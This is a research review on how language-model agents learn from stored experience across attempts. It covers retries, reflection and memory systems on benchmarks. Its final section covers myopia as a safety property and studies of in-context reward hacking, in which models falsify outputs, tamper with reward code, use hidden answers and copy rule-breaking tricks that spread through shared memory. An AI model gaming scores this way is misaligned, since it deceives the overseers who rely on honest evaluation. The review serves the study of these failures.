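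Chen and colleagues tested their models on runs six times as long as those in training, and switched them between Gaussian rewards and rewards of 0 or 1. Average regret stayed competitive with the standard algorithms, but the models trained on worked UCB examples were brittle. Their calculation errors jumped at round 51, the first round beyond the training length. A model trained only on rewards of 0 or 1 also made systematic mistakes with negative numbers when tested on Gaussian rewards, and then often didn't follow its own calculations. The model rewarded for matching UCB handled the change better, while results varied more for those trained on the bandits' own rewards.

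Jiang and colleagues tested their agents on Sokoban boards with more boxes and MineSweeper boards with more mines. At the hardest settings, multi-attempt training still beat ordinary training by about 10 percentage points in Sokoban and 5 in MineSweeper. In AlfWorld, they trained agents on four types of household task and held back two. Success at cooling an object and putting it away was 81.0 per cent, against 58.1 with ordinary training, and success at placing two objects was 50.2 per cent, against 36.0. Cooling an object closely resembles heating one, which was among the training tasks.

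All these tests stay within one family of tasks. None of the three training studies tested a model that had learned to explore in bandits on a household task or a text adventure, or the reverse. Their results suggest that models can learn exploration that carries over to longer, harder or somewhat different versions of the training tasks, but leave open whether a model can learn to explore in general.

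## How much can an agent gain from stored experience alone?

Giving a language model its earlier attempts, or notes about them, often raises its success rate when it tries again. But retrying without any memory also helps, and in several recent experiments the extra attempts alone produced most of the improvement.

### From one attempt to the next

An agent with memory works in a loop. It attempts a task, then a program or another model scores the attempt, and the agent stores a record of what happened. Before the next attempt, the agent selects from or condenses its stored records and adds the result to its context.

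The simplest memory stores raw trajectories, which preserves all the evidence, but it grows with every attempt and includes the failures. Kwon and colleagues found that showing a model its earlier programs made it about twice as likely to write one of them again. Reflexion (2023) carries forward only the agent's written reflections on its failures. ExpeL, which followed soon after, extracts general insights from many tasks and retrieves old trajectories that resemble the current one.

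*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) combines lessons with retrieval. After the agent finishes a task, a judge model without access to the right answer decides whether it succeeded. The agent's model then writes several lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice, and adds them to the store. For a new task, a search program finds the earlier tasks with the most similar text and adds their lessons to the agent's instructions. The store can therefore grow while the prompt stays short. The retrieval-augmented decision transformer (2024) applies the same idea to small transformers trained on recorded play. It fetches relevant parts of past trajectories from an external store, so the context doesn't have to hold whole episodes.

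### The same number of attempts without memory

An agent that keeps its best result will seem to improve even if it learns nothing. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

An agent that succeeds in 1 per cent of its attempts has a 26 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts, even if it remembers nothing between them. An agent with memory should therefore be compared with the same agent given the same number of attempts but no memory.

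Memory can do worse than this. Suppose it leads the agent to spend ten of the 30 attempts repeating earlier failures, and these fail again. Only 20 fresh attempts remain, and the chance of at least one success falls to 18 per cent. But if the memory also contains a lesson that raises the success rate of those 20 attempts to 2 per cent, the chance is 33 per cent, and at 5 per cent it is 64 per cent. In this example, the lesson makes up for the ten wasted attempts if it raises the success rate by about half, to just under 1.5 per cent.

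A second check is to compare the average score on each attempt. If the agent has no memory and attempts every task ten times, its average should be no higher on the tenth attempt than on the first. Many experiments instead drop a task once the agent has solved it, so the later attempts are mostly on hard tasks.

In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini attempt 75 real Python bugs six times each. It fixed the bug in 268 of 449 valid attempts, or 60 per cent. They then repeated each of the 181 failed attempts from the original code with the original prompt. Only 30 per cent of these retries succeeded, because the failures came disproportionately from hard bugs. Even so, the retries raised the share solved from 60 per cent after one attempt to 72 per cent after two. With a transcript of the failure in the retry prompt,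 the share after two attempts would have been 76 per cent.

### Trying the same task again

In the same experiment, the model had 181 retries in each condition. It fixed 54 bugs without memory, 71 with the transcript of the failed attempt, 67 with a lesson it wrote from that transcript, 64 with a short digest of the error messages extracted by a program, and 72 with both the lesson and the digest. None of these gains is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the confidence intervals range from a slight harm to a gain of 19 percentage points.

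The written lesson required an extra call to the model but was no better than the transcript. Its success rate was 1.7 percentage points lower (95 per cent interval from 8.7 lower to 4.9 higher). Memory may also help less than it appears to. When Ye, Zhou and colleagues ran the complete test suites, retries that had seen the previous test output were more likely to have broken something else.

Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) made the comparison over six attempts in *VRL-Bench*. Their agents worked on MiniWoB, a collection of small web-page tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shop where the agent must buy a product matching a description. All versions of an agent shared the same first attempt and retried only the failed tasks. Besides Reflexion, they adapted Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE, which each maintain a single document of advice. Dynamic Cheatsheet rewrites the document each time, while ACE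 only adds to it. VEX², their own method, has the model list rival plans and divide the remaining attempts among them. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within six attempts.

| Task and model | No memory | Reflexion | Dynamic Cheatsheet | ACE | VEX² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | 85.8 | 89.4 | 93.9 |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | 81.6 | 84.5 | 87.0 |
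| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | 79.2 | 82.7 | 84.1 |
| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45 | 51 | 46 | 59 | 61 |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39 | 55 | 45 | 50 | 56 |
| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50 | 46 | 39 | 45 | 58 |

Each of the three older methods helped in some cases and hurt in others. Reflexion, for example, solved 16 more of the 100 WebShop goals with GPT-5.4 nano and four fewer with GLM-4.7-FlashX. VEX² beat plain retries every time, although its two leads with GLM could be due to chance. Nobody has yet tested it on tasks its designers did not choose.

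A further experiment separates the effect of reading reflections from that of writing them. Bai and colleagues had an agent based on GPT-4o mini write a reflection after every failure, but varied how often it saw them before an attempt. On 134 household tasks in AlfWorld, an agent that always saw its reflections had solved 76.1 per cent after three attempts and made no progress in the next three. An agent that saw them three times out of four reached 81.3 per cent, and one that never saw them reached 74.6 per cent. On 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require combining several facts, seeing reflections gave the agent a small lead on the second to fourth attempts. By the fifth, the agent that did not see them had solved 50 questions, against 49 for the agent that did.

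These differences are small. The gap between 76.1 and 81.3 per cent is only seven tasks. But in AlfWorld, the agent with constant reflection solved 15 tasks that the agent without reflections missed, and missed 13 that the latter solved. Some of this difference would occur between any two sets of random attempts, so it is only weak evidence that reflections steer an agent away from solutions it would otherwise find.

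Reflection can also save attempts without changing the final result much. In *DecompGym* (2026), models design algorithms that split a large optimisation problem into smaller ones. One retry with a reflection and the previous program fixed 94 of the 119 first attempts that failed, while a fresh attempt fixed 67. With reflection, the models had solved 963 of 972 cases after three attempts and 970 after ten. With fresh attempts, they needed ten to reach 963. That left only nine cases unsolved, so the final difference could not have been large. Harder problems might have preserved more of the early lead.

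### Lessons from other tasks

Even when every task is new, an agent may learn from earlier tasks how a website or a company's files work. Ouyang and colleagues tested ReasoningBank on 684 tasks from WebArena, a set of realistic websites. The success rate rose from 40.5 to 48.8 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7 to 53.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 41.7 to 46.3 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash also had five attempts per task. Its best-of-five score was 42.2 per cent without memory and 55.1 with it. A single attempt with memory scored 49.7, so lessons from other tasks raised the score more than four extra attempts did. If the system failed to recognise a correct attempt among the five, this comparison understates what the extra attempts found. Lessons from failures also contributed to the gain, since a single attempt scored 46.5 with lessons from successes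 alone.

A broader test did not confirm the advantage. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, ran ReasoningBank three times with GPT-5 mini. Without memory, the newer model and an improved agent program solved 54.8 per cent of WebArena's tasks, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved with ReasoningBank on a smaller selection of them. Adding ReasoningBank raised this by 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. Agent Workflow Memory, which stores step-by-step routines from successful attempts, lowered it by 0.7 points.

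Ye, Li and colleagues then shuffled the tasks. The usual order runs roughly from easy to hard, which gives the agent a chance to collect sound lessons early. In random order, memory *reduced* performance by 4.5 points. An agent without memory treats each task separately, so the order shouldn't affect it, and the loss must come from what the memory added. The memory received the true result of each task, so poor judging doesn't explain the loss. Memory also increased the spread between repeated runs in 17 of 24 comparisons, because a chance event early in a run changes what the agent stores and therefore everything after it.

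The benefit is more reliable when the agent would otherwise have to rediscover the same facts. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) tested three memory systems in six simulated workplaces, and the agent's score rose in all 18 combinations. In the workplace where finding information took the most effort, memory reduced tool calls from 71.6 to between 17.7 and 19.3. With the two systems that search an indexed memory, the cost of a run fell from $54.30 to between $7 and $9. Less searching can also produce more correct answers, because it leaves the agent enough of its budget to finish the calculation.

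### Learning the rules of unfamiliar games

Websites and programming are poor tests of learning because a model's training already covers much of what they involve. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces 20 text games with hidden and often counterintuitive rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion, but hard work does not. Agents play each game five times, except for the five hardest, which they play ten times.

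The table compares ways of carrying experience from one episode to the next. Scores run from 0 to 100. Best score is the highest in a series of episodes, and learning gain is the average score in the last few episodes minus the average in the first few. EvoTest rewrites the agent's instructions and a small program that tracks the state of the game.

| Memory | Kimi K3: best score | Kimi K3: average | Kimi K3: learning gain | Opus 5: best score | Opus 5: average | Opus 5: learning gain |
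|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 31.9 | +0.3 | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Raw history | 63.3 | 48.0 | +16.9 | 60.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| Reflexion | 61.6 | 40.4 | +14.8 | 64.8 | 48.8 | +11.6 |
| EvoTest | 62.4 | 48.0 | +1.8 | 66.1 | 51.3 | +9.4 |
| ReasoningBank | 59.9 | 40.1 | +8.3 | 60.2 | 45.3 | +12.3 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 56.1 | 37.0 | +4.8 | 50.7 | 37.8 | +0.7 |

Without memory, the language models did not improve over the episodes, and with the raw history they improved by 11 to 17 points. This is some of the best evidence that language models learn from their own record. The raw history raised Kimi K3's average by 16.1 points but its best score by only 8.6, because an agent without memory also gets five or ten chances at a good result by luck.

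No form of memory is best for every model. Kimi K3 learned most from raw histories, while Claude Opus 5 scored higher with EvoTest and Reflexion. More flexible programs did better than any method in the table. With Claude Code, which lets the model consult its records, run calculations and check a plan at any point, Opus 5 had an average best score of 81.8 and a learning gain of 27.1.

Human players reached 84.3, but that figure is inflated because it uses the best of 21 to 30 players in each game, whereas the agents' scores are averages over repeated trials. Comparing their behaviour is more informative. In games that stay the same from episode to episode, the agents repeated their earlier actions more closely than the three best players did, with an average similarity between successive action sequences of 0.66, compared with 0.54 for the players.

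Half of the games change their characters, objects or layout in every episode but keep the underlying rule. To measure transfer, Li and colleagues compared these with versions that stay the same. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.90 points per episode when the game stayed the same and by 2.23 when it changed. Opus 5's rate fell only from 4.10 to 3.51, and Qwen 3.8 Max improved slightly faster in the changing games. Systems that transferred well had worked out why an action succeeded. Others sometimes remembered only that the third item on a menu was right, and chose the third item again after the menu changed.

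### Twelve hours on one task

Much longer runs show how the gains level off. For *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance's Seed team gave agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks in science, software, mathematics, office work and games. The agents can test their work locally and submit it for scoring as they go. Averaged over all tasks, the best score so far after time $t$ closely follows

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\mathrm{mid}}/t)^{\beta}},$$

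where $S_{\max}$ is the level at which the curve flattens, $t_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the time it takes to get halfway there, and $\beta$ sets how steep the rise is. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.0 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after 12. The last eight hours added less than the two before them.

This curve follows from a model in which each solved part of a task makes other parts easier. The good fit is weak evidence for that model, since three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well. A best-so-far score also never falls, and repeated independent attempts would also produce a curve that rises and flattens.

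A controlled comparison on 17 tasks gave Opus 4.8 either 12 uninterrupted hours or six separate two-hour periods, each starting from scratch, with only the best result counting. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the restarts 36.1. This is the strongest evidence that accumulated experience helps more than using the same time for fresh attempts. But the continuous agent also kept its files and could continue a half-finished program, so some of the 6.9-point difference may come from saved work rather than learning. The restarting agent also couldn't complete any task that needed more than two hours of work.

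Progress can be uneven. In one run, a GPT-5.5 agent had to reconstruct the published analysis of a gravitational-wave signal. Its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over 224 submissions, but only 27 of them improved it by at least 0.1 points. The judge scored different parts of the analysis separately, and the largest jump came after the agent had learned from these scores which part was weakest.

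Newer models also gain more from the same amount of time. On 18 tasks where models made similar first attempts, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, improved about eight times as much in the first two hours as GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025. Without restarts for each model, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from better use of feedback and how much from better individual attempts.

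### Where the gains run out

Stored experience helps only if the relevant part reaches the model. In Ma and colleagues' interrupted bandit, a transformer had to explore again once its early pulls dropped out of its context. Language-model agents can write notes to files, but a longer context still helps. On 42 EdgeBench tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher with a million-token context than with a 200,000-token one after two hours, and 4.4 points higher after 12 hours. Because the lead didn't grow with time, better recall of the distant past is probably not the main cause. Long histories are also expensive. In *Grounding Agent Memory*, keeping the full history sometimes earned the highest score, but in one workplace it made the agent more expensive to run than having no memory.

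Search can retrieve a wrong lesson as easily as a right one, and the error then spreads to later tasks. In the WebArena experiments by Ye, Li and colleagues, a map site sometimes failed to load, and the agent estimated a distance with a formula for straight lines across a globe. The estimate was occasionally accepted, so the agent stored the method and used it more and more often. It also kept advising itself to use programming interfaces that its browser didn't offer. Adding scoring criteria, error messages and a clearer description of the browser to the process that writes lessons recovered only 31 per cent of the loss seen with tasks in shuffled order.

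The record contains nothing about actions the agent never took, so the agent can get locked into a poor choice, as it can in a bandit problem. In one of Li and colleagues' games, the player combines ingredients to make gems. After a single failed combination, EvoTest wrote an instruction to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. The agent followed the instruction, so it never tried the combination that would have shown the instruction was wrong. A raw history would at least have recorded that only one combination had failed.

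An agent asked to diagnose its failures may not change its approach. In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), agents that had failed a puzzle about unscrewing bolts wrote a summary of the failure and a strategy for the next attempt. In all 24 summaries from the main test, the agents blamed faulty execution or observation. They said to continue with the failed plan in 15 summaries and never proposed a different one. Over 72 retries, memory had no detectable effect on how often agents completed the puzzle.

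The model must also be able to produce the solution, or at least the steps that lead to it. In the bug-fixing experiment, 63 of the 181 failures remained unsolved in all five kinds of retry. That doesn't prove that the model couldn't solve them, since a bug that it fixes 10 per cent of the time would remain unsolved after five retries 59 per cent of the time. Better evidence comes from the games with hidden rules, where Qwen 3.8 Max had a learning gain of 25.2 points and GPT-5 mini only 9.2, although both used the same agent program and memory format. Memory can supply facts that were missing from training, but the model still has to think of an informative test and draw the right conclusion from it.

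Rare or uninformative rewards make learning harder still. Agent Workflow Memory learns only from successes, so its store stays empty until the first one, and it gained little in the games. Ye, Zhou and colleagues found that telling the agent only that its previous attempt had failed was not significantly different from a plain retry. GPT-5.4 mini's fix rate was 12.2 percentage points higher with the transcript than with this notice, though the larger GPT-5.4 showed no significant difference. Much of what agents learn from a failure thus seems to come from details that a single reward at the end does not contain.

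### Memory compared with training

Few experiments give the same tasks to an agent with memory and to one that learns by changing its weights. *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (2026) made this comparison with Qwen2.5-7B. On AIME mathematics problems, building the memory took 10.5 hours, while training with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models, took 19.5. The times were 9.3 and 17.6 hours for science questions, and 2.7 and 9.7 hours for following instructions. Time alone doesn't determine which method is better, since the faster one may end with lower performance. The transformers of Laskin and colleagues, for example, learned faster than their source algorithms but performed slightly worse in the end.

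The strongest results come from training a model to use its memory. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team did this on a very large scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Their agent, AdA, followed the approach of RL² but used a transformer as its memory. A program generated an enormous variety of three-dimensional worlds with different objects, rules and goals, and prioritised tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent. On new tasks from the same generator, AdA improved within a few trials, about as quickly as human players. It adapted better with a larger network, a longer memory and more varied training tasks.

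AdA's scores rose from trial to trial, which wouldn't happen if its attempts were independent. The new tasks shared their controls, physics and kinds of rules with the training tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how well AdA would adapt to a completely different environment. Jiang and colleagues trained a language model with a similar multi-attempt objective, but only on a few families of tasks. It remains open how much a language model would gain from the record of its own attempts if it were trained on as broad a range of tasks as AdA.

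## Does learning across episodes lead an agent to optimise beyond the current one?

An agent that improves with every episode may still pursue reward only within the current one. This is called myopia, and it has attracted interest as a safety property because a myopic agent has no reason to accept a worse result now for a better one later. For example, *Open Problems with Myopia* points out that a myopic system that imitates people would never give someone a simple plan just because that would make the person easier to imitate.

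### Learning from every episode, planning for one

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) formalises the idea with an agent called BoMAI, which runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The operator reads its output and enters its rewards, and the episode ends when the operator leaves. BoMAI can't affect the outside world before then, and by then it has received all the episode's rewards, so gaining power outside the room can't increase them.

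At the start of episode $i$, BoMAI works out which model of the world is most probable given its history. It then picks the policy with the highest expected reward under that model,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} r_{(i,j)} \,\middle|\, h_{<i}\right],$$

where $m$ is the number of steps in an episode and $h_{<i}$ is the record of all earlier episodes. The sum covers one episode, but the expectation depends on all the episodes before it. An agent can therefore learn from any number of past episodes and remain myopic.

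Myopia makes exploration harder, because much of what an agent learns by exploring is useful only later. In a bandit where each pull is a separate episode, a myopic agent always picks the arm with the highest expected reward, so it can get stuck on a worse arm, much as the greedy rule can. Cohen and colleagues therefore let a human mentor choose the actions in some episodes, more often when the agent expects to learn more from them. They prove that the share of episodes the mentor controls falls to zero and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor. But the proof requires the true world to be among the models BoMAI considers, so the agent would need far too much computation to build.

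*MONA* (2025) proposes a more practical method, which optimises each action for its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which replaces later rewards. The paper proves that such an agent has an incentive to influence its present reward and approval but not later ones, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning creates an incentive to influence both present and later rewards. The agent could still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

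### Giving up reward now for reward later

Suppose an action lowers reward by one point in this episode and raises it by three in the next. A model that reads its past episodes but maximises only the current episode's reward won't take that action. A network trained like RL² on reward summed over episodes will take it, if it has learned its objective well. So will an agent trained with the next episode's reward weighted at 60 per cent, as in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, because the weighted gain of $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$ points is more than the one point lost.

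A model may also find a flaw in how its work is scored and exploit it more with every attempt. It can do this and still be myopic if each exploit raises the current score, so myopia doesn't prevent the serious harm this can cause. Only training that counts reward from later episodes, in full or at a discount, gives a model a direct incentive to give up reward in the current episode for reward in later ones.

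Rising scores are therefore weak evidence about how far ahead an agent optimises. A better test is whether it accepts a lower score now to get a higher one later. This test is also imperfect, because a transformer trained to imitate UCB copies the pulls of unpromising arms that UCB makes to gain information, even though the transformer's own training loss contains no reward.

### How an outer loop reveals a hidden incentive

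Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built a very simple test of this kind. An agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action, with these rewards:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current step, but cooperating adds a full point to the next reward. Always cooperating earns 0 per step, and always defecting earns −0.5. A learner that optimises only its immediate reward should still defect, and a standard algorithm with a discount factor of zero did.

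Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although each learner's own updates still used only immediate reward. The outer loop compares learners by the rewards they receive, which include the benefits of their earlier cooperation. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when a learner behaves as if it did not exist. In their terms, the outer loop had revealed the incentive to cooperate.

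Further experiments identified two causes of cooperation. The first was the number of steps over which the outer loop summed reward. Cooperation appeared when the outer loop instead maximised reward summed over several steps, but not when the sum covered only one. The second was skewed data, which can arise without an outer loop. Q-learning with a discount factor of zero kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. The learner mostly repeated its last action, so its data mainly paired cooperation with a reward of 0 and defection with −0.5, which made defection look worse than it was.

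A model that learns only from its context could make the same mistake. Suppose its record, starting after a defection, contains ten cooperative moves followed by ten defections. The average reward is −0.1 for cooperating and −0.4 for defecting, so a model that greedily picks the action with the higher average will cooperate from then on, even though defecting would earn more at every step. It would look as if it were investing in the future, despite having no long-term goal. BoMAI can avoid this mistake because its models of the world use the whole history.

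Krueger and colleagues moved learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's cooperation went to another. This nearly eliminated the problem in their simple tests, although up to 20 per cent of moves were still cooperative in some settings with small populations. Swapping learners didn't work in a simulated news service, where recommendations changed readers' interests and how often they returned. With population-based training, the service's predictions improved faster, but its readership and their interests also shifted faster. The researchers had built these shifts into the simulation, so the result shows that a training method can amplify them, but not how common they are in practice.

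Developers of language-model agents could create a similar outer loop by accident. If they test several memory systems over ten attempts and keep the one with the best final score, they favour systems that sacrifice early attempts to learn more for later ones. This could happen even if they only ever prompt the agent to succeed at the current attempt.

### Gaming the current score

In 2024, Pan, Jones and colleagues showed in *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* that feedback can lead a language model to start gaming its goal without any change to its weights. For example, an agent that rewrites its social-media posts to get more engagement may also make them more toxic, even if it aims only to make the next post better.

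*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) tested four OpenAI models on tasks in which only dishonest behaviour earned a high reward. In one task, the model had to check whether a list of jobs was complete. It wasn't, but the model was rewarded only if it falsified the list. After each low-scoring attempt, the model saw its reward, reflected on how to do better and tried again with the whole record in its context.

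GPT-4o mini never gamed this task in 10,000 single attempts, but did so in 2 per cent of runs with reflection. Other models' rates rose from just above zero to as much as 97 per cent. Repeated attempts alone can't explain GPT-4o mini's result. Its true rate on single attempts was probably below 0.03 per cent. Even at 0.03 per cent, it would need about 67 independent attempts to reach 2 per cent, and its runs in the tests across all tasks had only ten.

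These results don't show that the models became less myopic, because in each attempt the model aimed at that attempt's reward, and a run ended at the first success. The models also had no honest way to score well on the tasks, and reflection alone never led one to tamper with the code that calculated its reward. McKee-Reid and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on high-scoring attempts from such runs. In two of three repetitions, the resulting model occasionally tampered with its reward even without reflection, so fine-tuning can carry gaming found in context over into the weights.

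More recent models also game flawed scores. *COBALT* (2026) gave models faulty tests as feedback on their code, and even the latest models often adapted their code to those tests. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), models played ten word games in a row with full memory of the earlier ones, and the answers were available somewhere the models weren't meant to look. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often found the answers only after several games and then almost always used them again. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 never did.

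The late discoveries are weak evidence of learning, because a small fixed chance of discovery in each game would also produce some late ones. The near-certain repetition is better evidence that memory matters. But repetition doesn't require the agent to optimise beyond the current game, since looking up the answer helps it win that game.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave seven models records of earlier actions and their ratings. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took an action that had earned high ratings but harmed the user or the business in more than 60 per cent of 40 cases. No model did so without the records. Telling the models to treat the records only as reference material lowered the average rate from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent.

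Shao and colleagues wrote those records by hand, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents would gather such experience themselves. In a simulation where a customer-service agent did gather its own experience, it behaved steadily until about round 60, then suddenly got much worse. It had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began to associate refunds with success.

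### Copying a trick or pursuing a score

One objection is that these agents only imitate their records rather than pursue a goal. The weak effect of reward text on the programs that small models write supports this. But imitation can't explain how a model first discovers a trick. In McKee-Reid and colleagues' runs, the record before the first dishonest attempt contained no dishonest success to copy. Either the low score or the request to reflect must have prompted the change, and the main comparison doesn't separate the two.

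Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested imitation more directly. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which broke the rule 7 per cent of the time when working alone. Vaid then showed agents the same rule-breaking code from a teammate and changed only the verdict on the code.

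Ninety-six per cent of agents copied the code when the record marked it as accepted, and 68 per cent still did when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The added line should have made no difference if agents only imitated, and should have reduced copying much more if they only pursued acceptance, although some may have thought the rejected code would still pass the tests. Both the presence of the code and the verdict therefore mattered, but the presence of the code seems to have had the larger effect.

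Agents also copied the accepted code slightly less often when Vaid presented it as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84 agents) than when it came from a teammate (all 84).

In another experiment, the agents started with an empty record, so they had no earlier attempts to copy. Of 68 single agents who were told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 broke the rule. Of 68 team agents who were not told this, only 4 did. Vaid suggests that agents interpret acceptance as permission, so the result doesn't prove that they pursue a score. But it rules out imitation of earlier attempts as the only cause of the rule-breaking.

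None of these language-model experiments gave an agent the chance to accept a lower score now for a higher one later. They show that feedback can lead models to exploit a flawed score, sometimes without an example, but they don't show that models pursue reward across episodes. A version of the prisoner's dilemma test with the record in the prompt would be more informative.

### Finding a flaw once

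Weak exploration offers some protection against gaming the scoring, because an agent that settles on an honest method may never find a flaw to exploit. In single-game tests by Roth and colleagues, most models looked for forbidden shortcuts more often as the games got harder, so agents that can succeed honestly may have less reason to look for them.

But an agent with memory may need to find a flaw only once to keep exploiting it. Suppose agents have a 1 in 1,000 chance per episode of finding the flaw. Without memory, they exploit it in about ten of 10,000 episodes. If they share a memory and always reuse what they find, they first find it after about 1,000 episodes on average and exploit it in the remaining 9,000 or so. *MemRL* (2026), whose agents store learned values with their memories, warns that a false success can quickly become established and spread in this way.

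Whether other agents will use a newly discovered trick depends on the model and on how the trick looks. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models with a flawed evaluator until the models cheated. They then gave a new model ten passing programs that these models had written for other tasks, to use as references. The table shows the share of the new model's programs that cheated.

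| New model | Trick resembling ordinary test set-up | Trick that looks out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

When Hu and colleagues passed programs along a chain of agents, genuine solutions usually diluted the tricks. On hard tasks, where genuine solutions were scarce, some tricks persisted after the original source had left the chain. In one case, the tricks became more common, and the code included increasingly persuasive justifications for them.

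The ranking of models was different in Vaid's experiments, where the OpenAI models often copied accepted tricks, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The two studies used different versions of these models and different tasks, so neither supports a general ranking of developers.

The form of memory also affects how often agents repeat a trick. In Vaid's experiments, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted trick cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first problem had an empty record. Among fresh agents that received only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39 per cent. Condensed notes may therefore carry less of the habit than a full record, although notes that describe a trick explicitly could carry more.

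Shared records can also spread corrections. With one cheating teammate, 61 of 80 agents broke the rule without a warning, 12 did after one honest warning, and 2 did after two. In another of Vaid's experiments, warnings were much less effective when the record marked the trick as accepted. In that case, 82 per cent of warned agents still cheated, compared with 20 per cent when the record carried no verdict.
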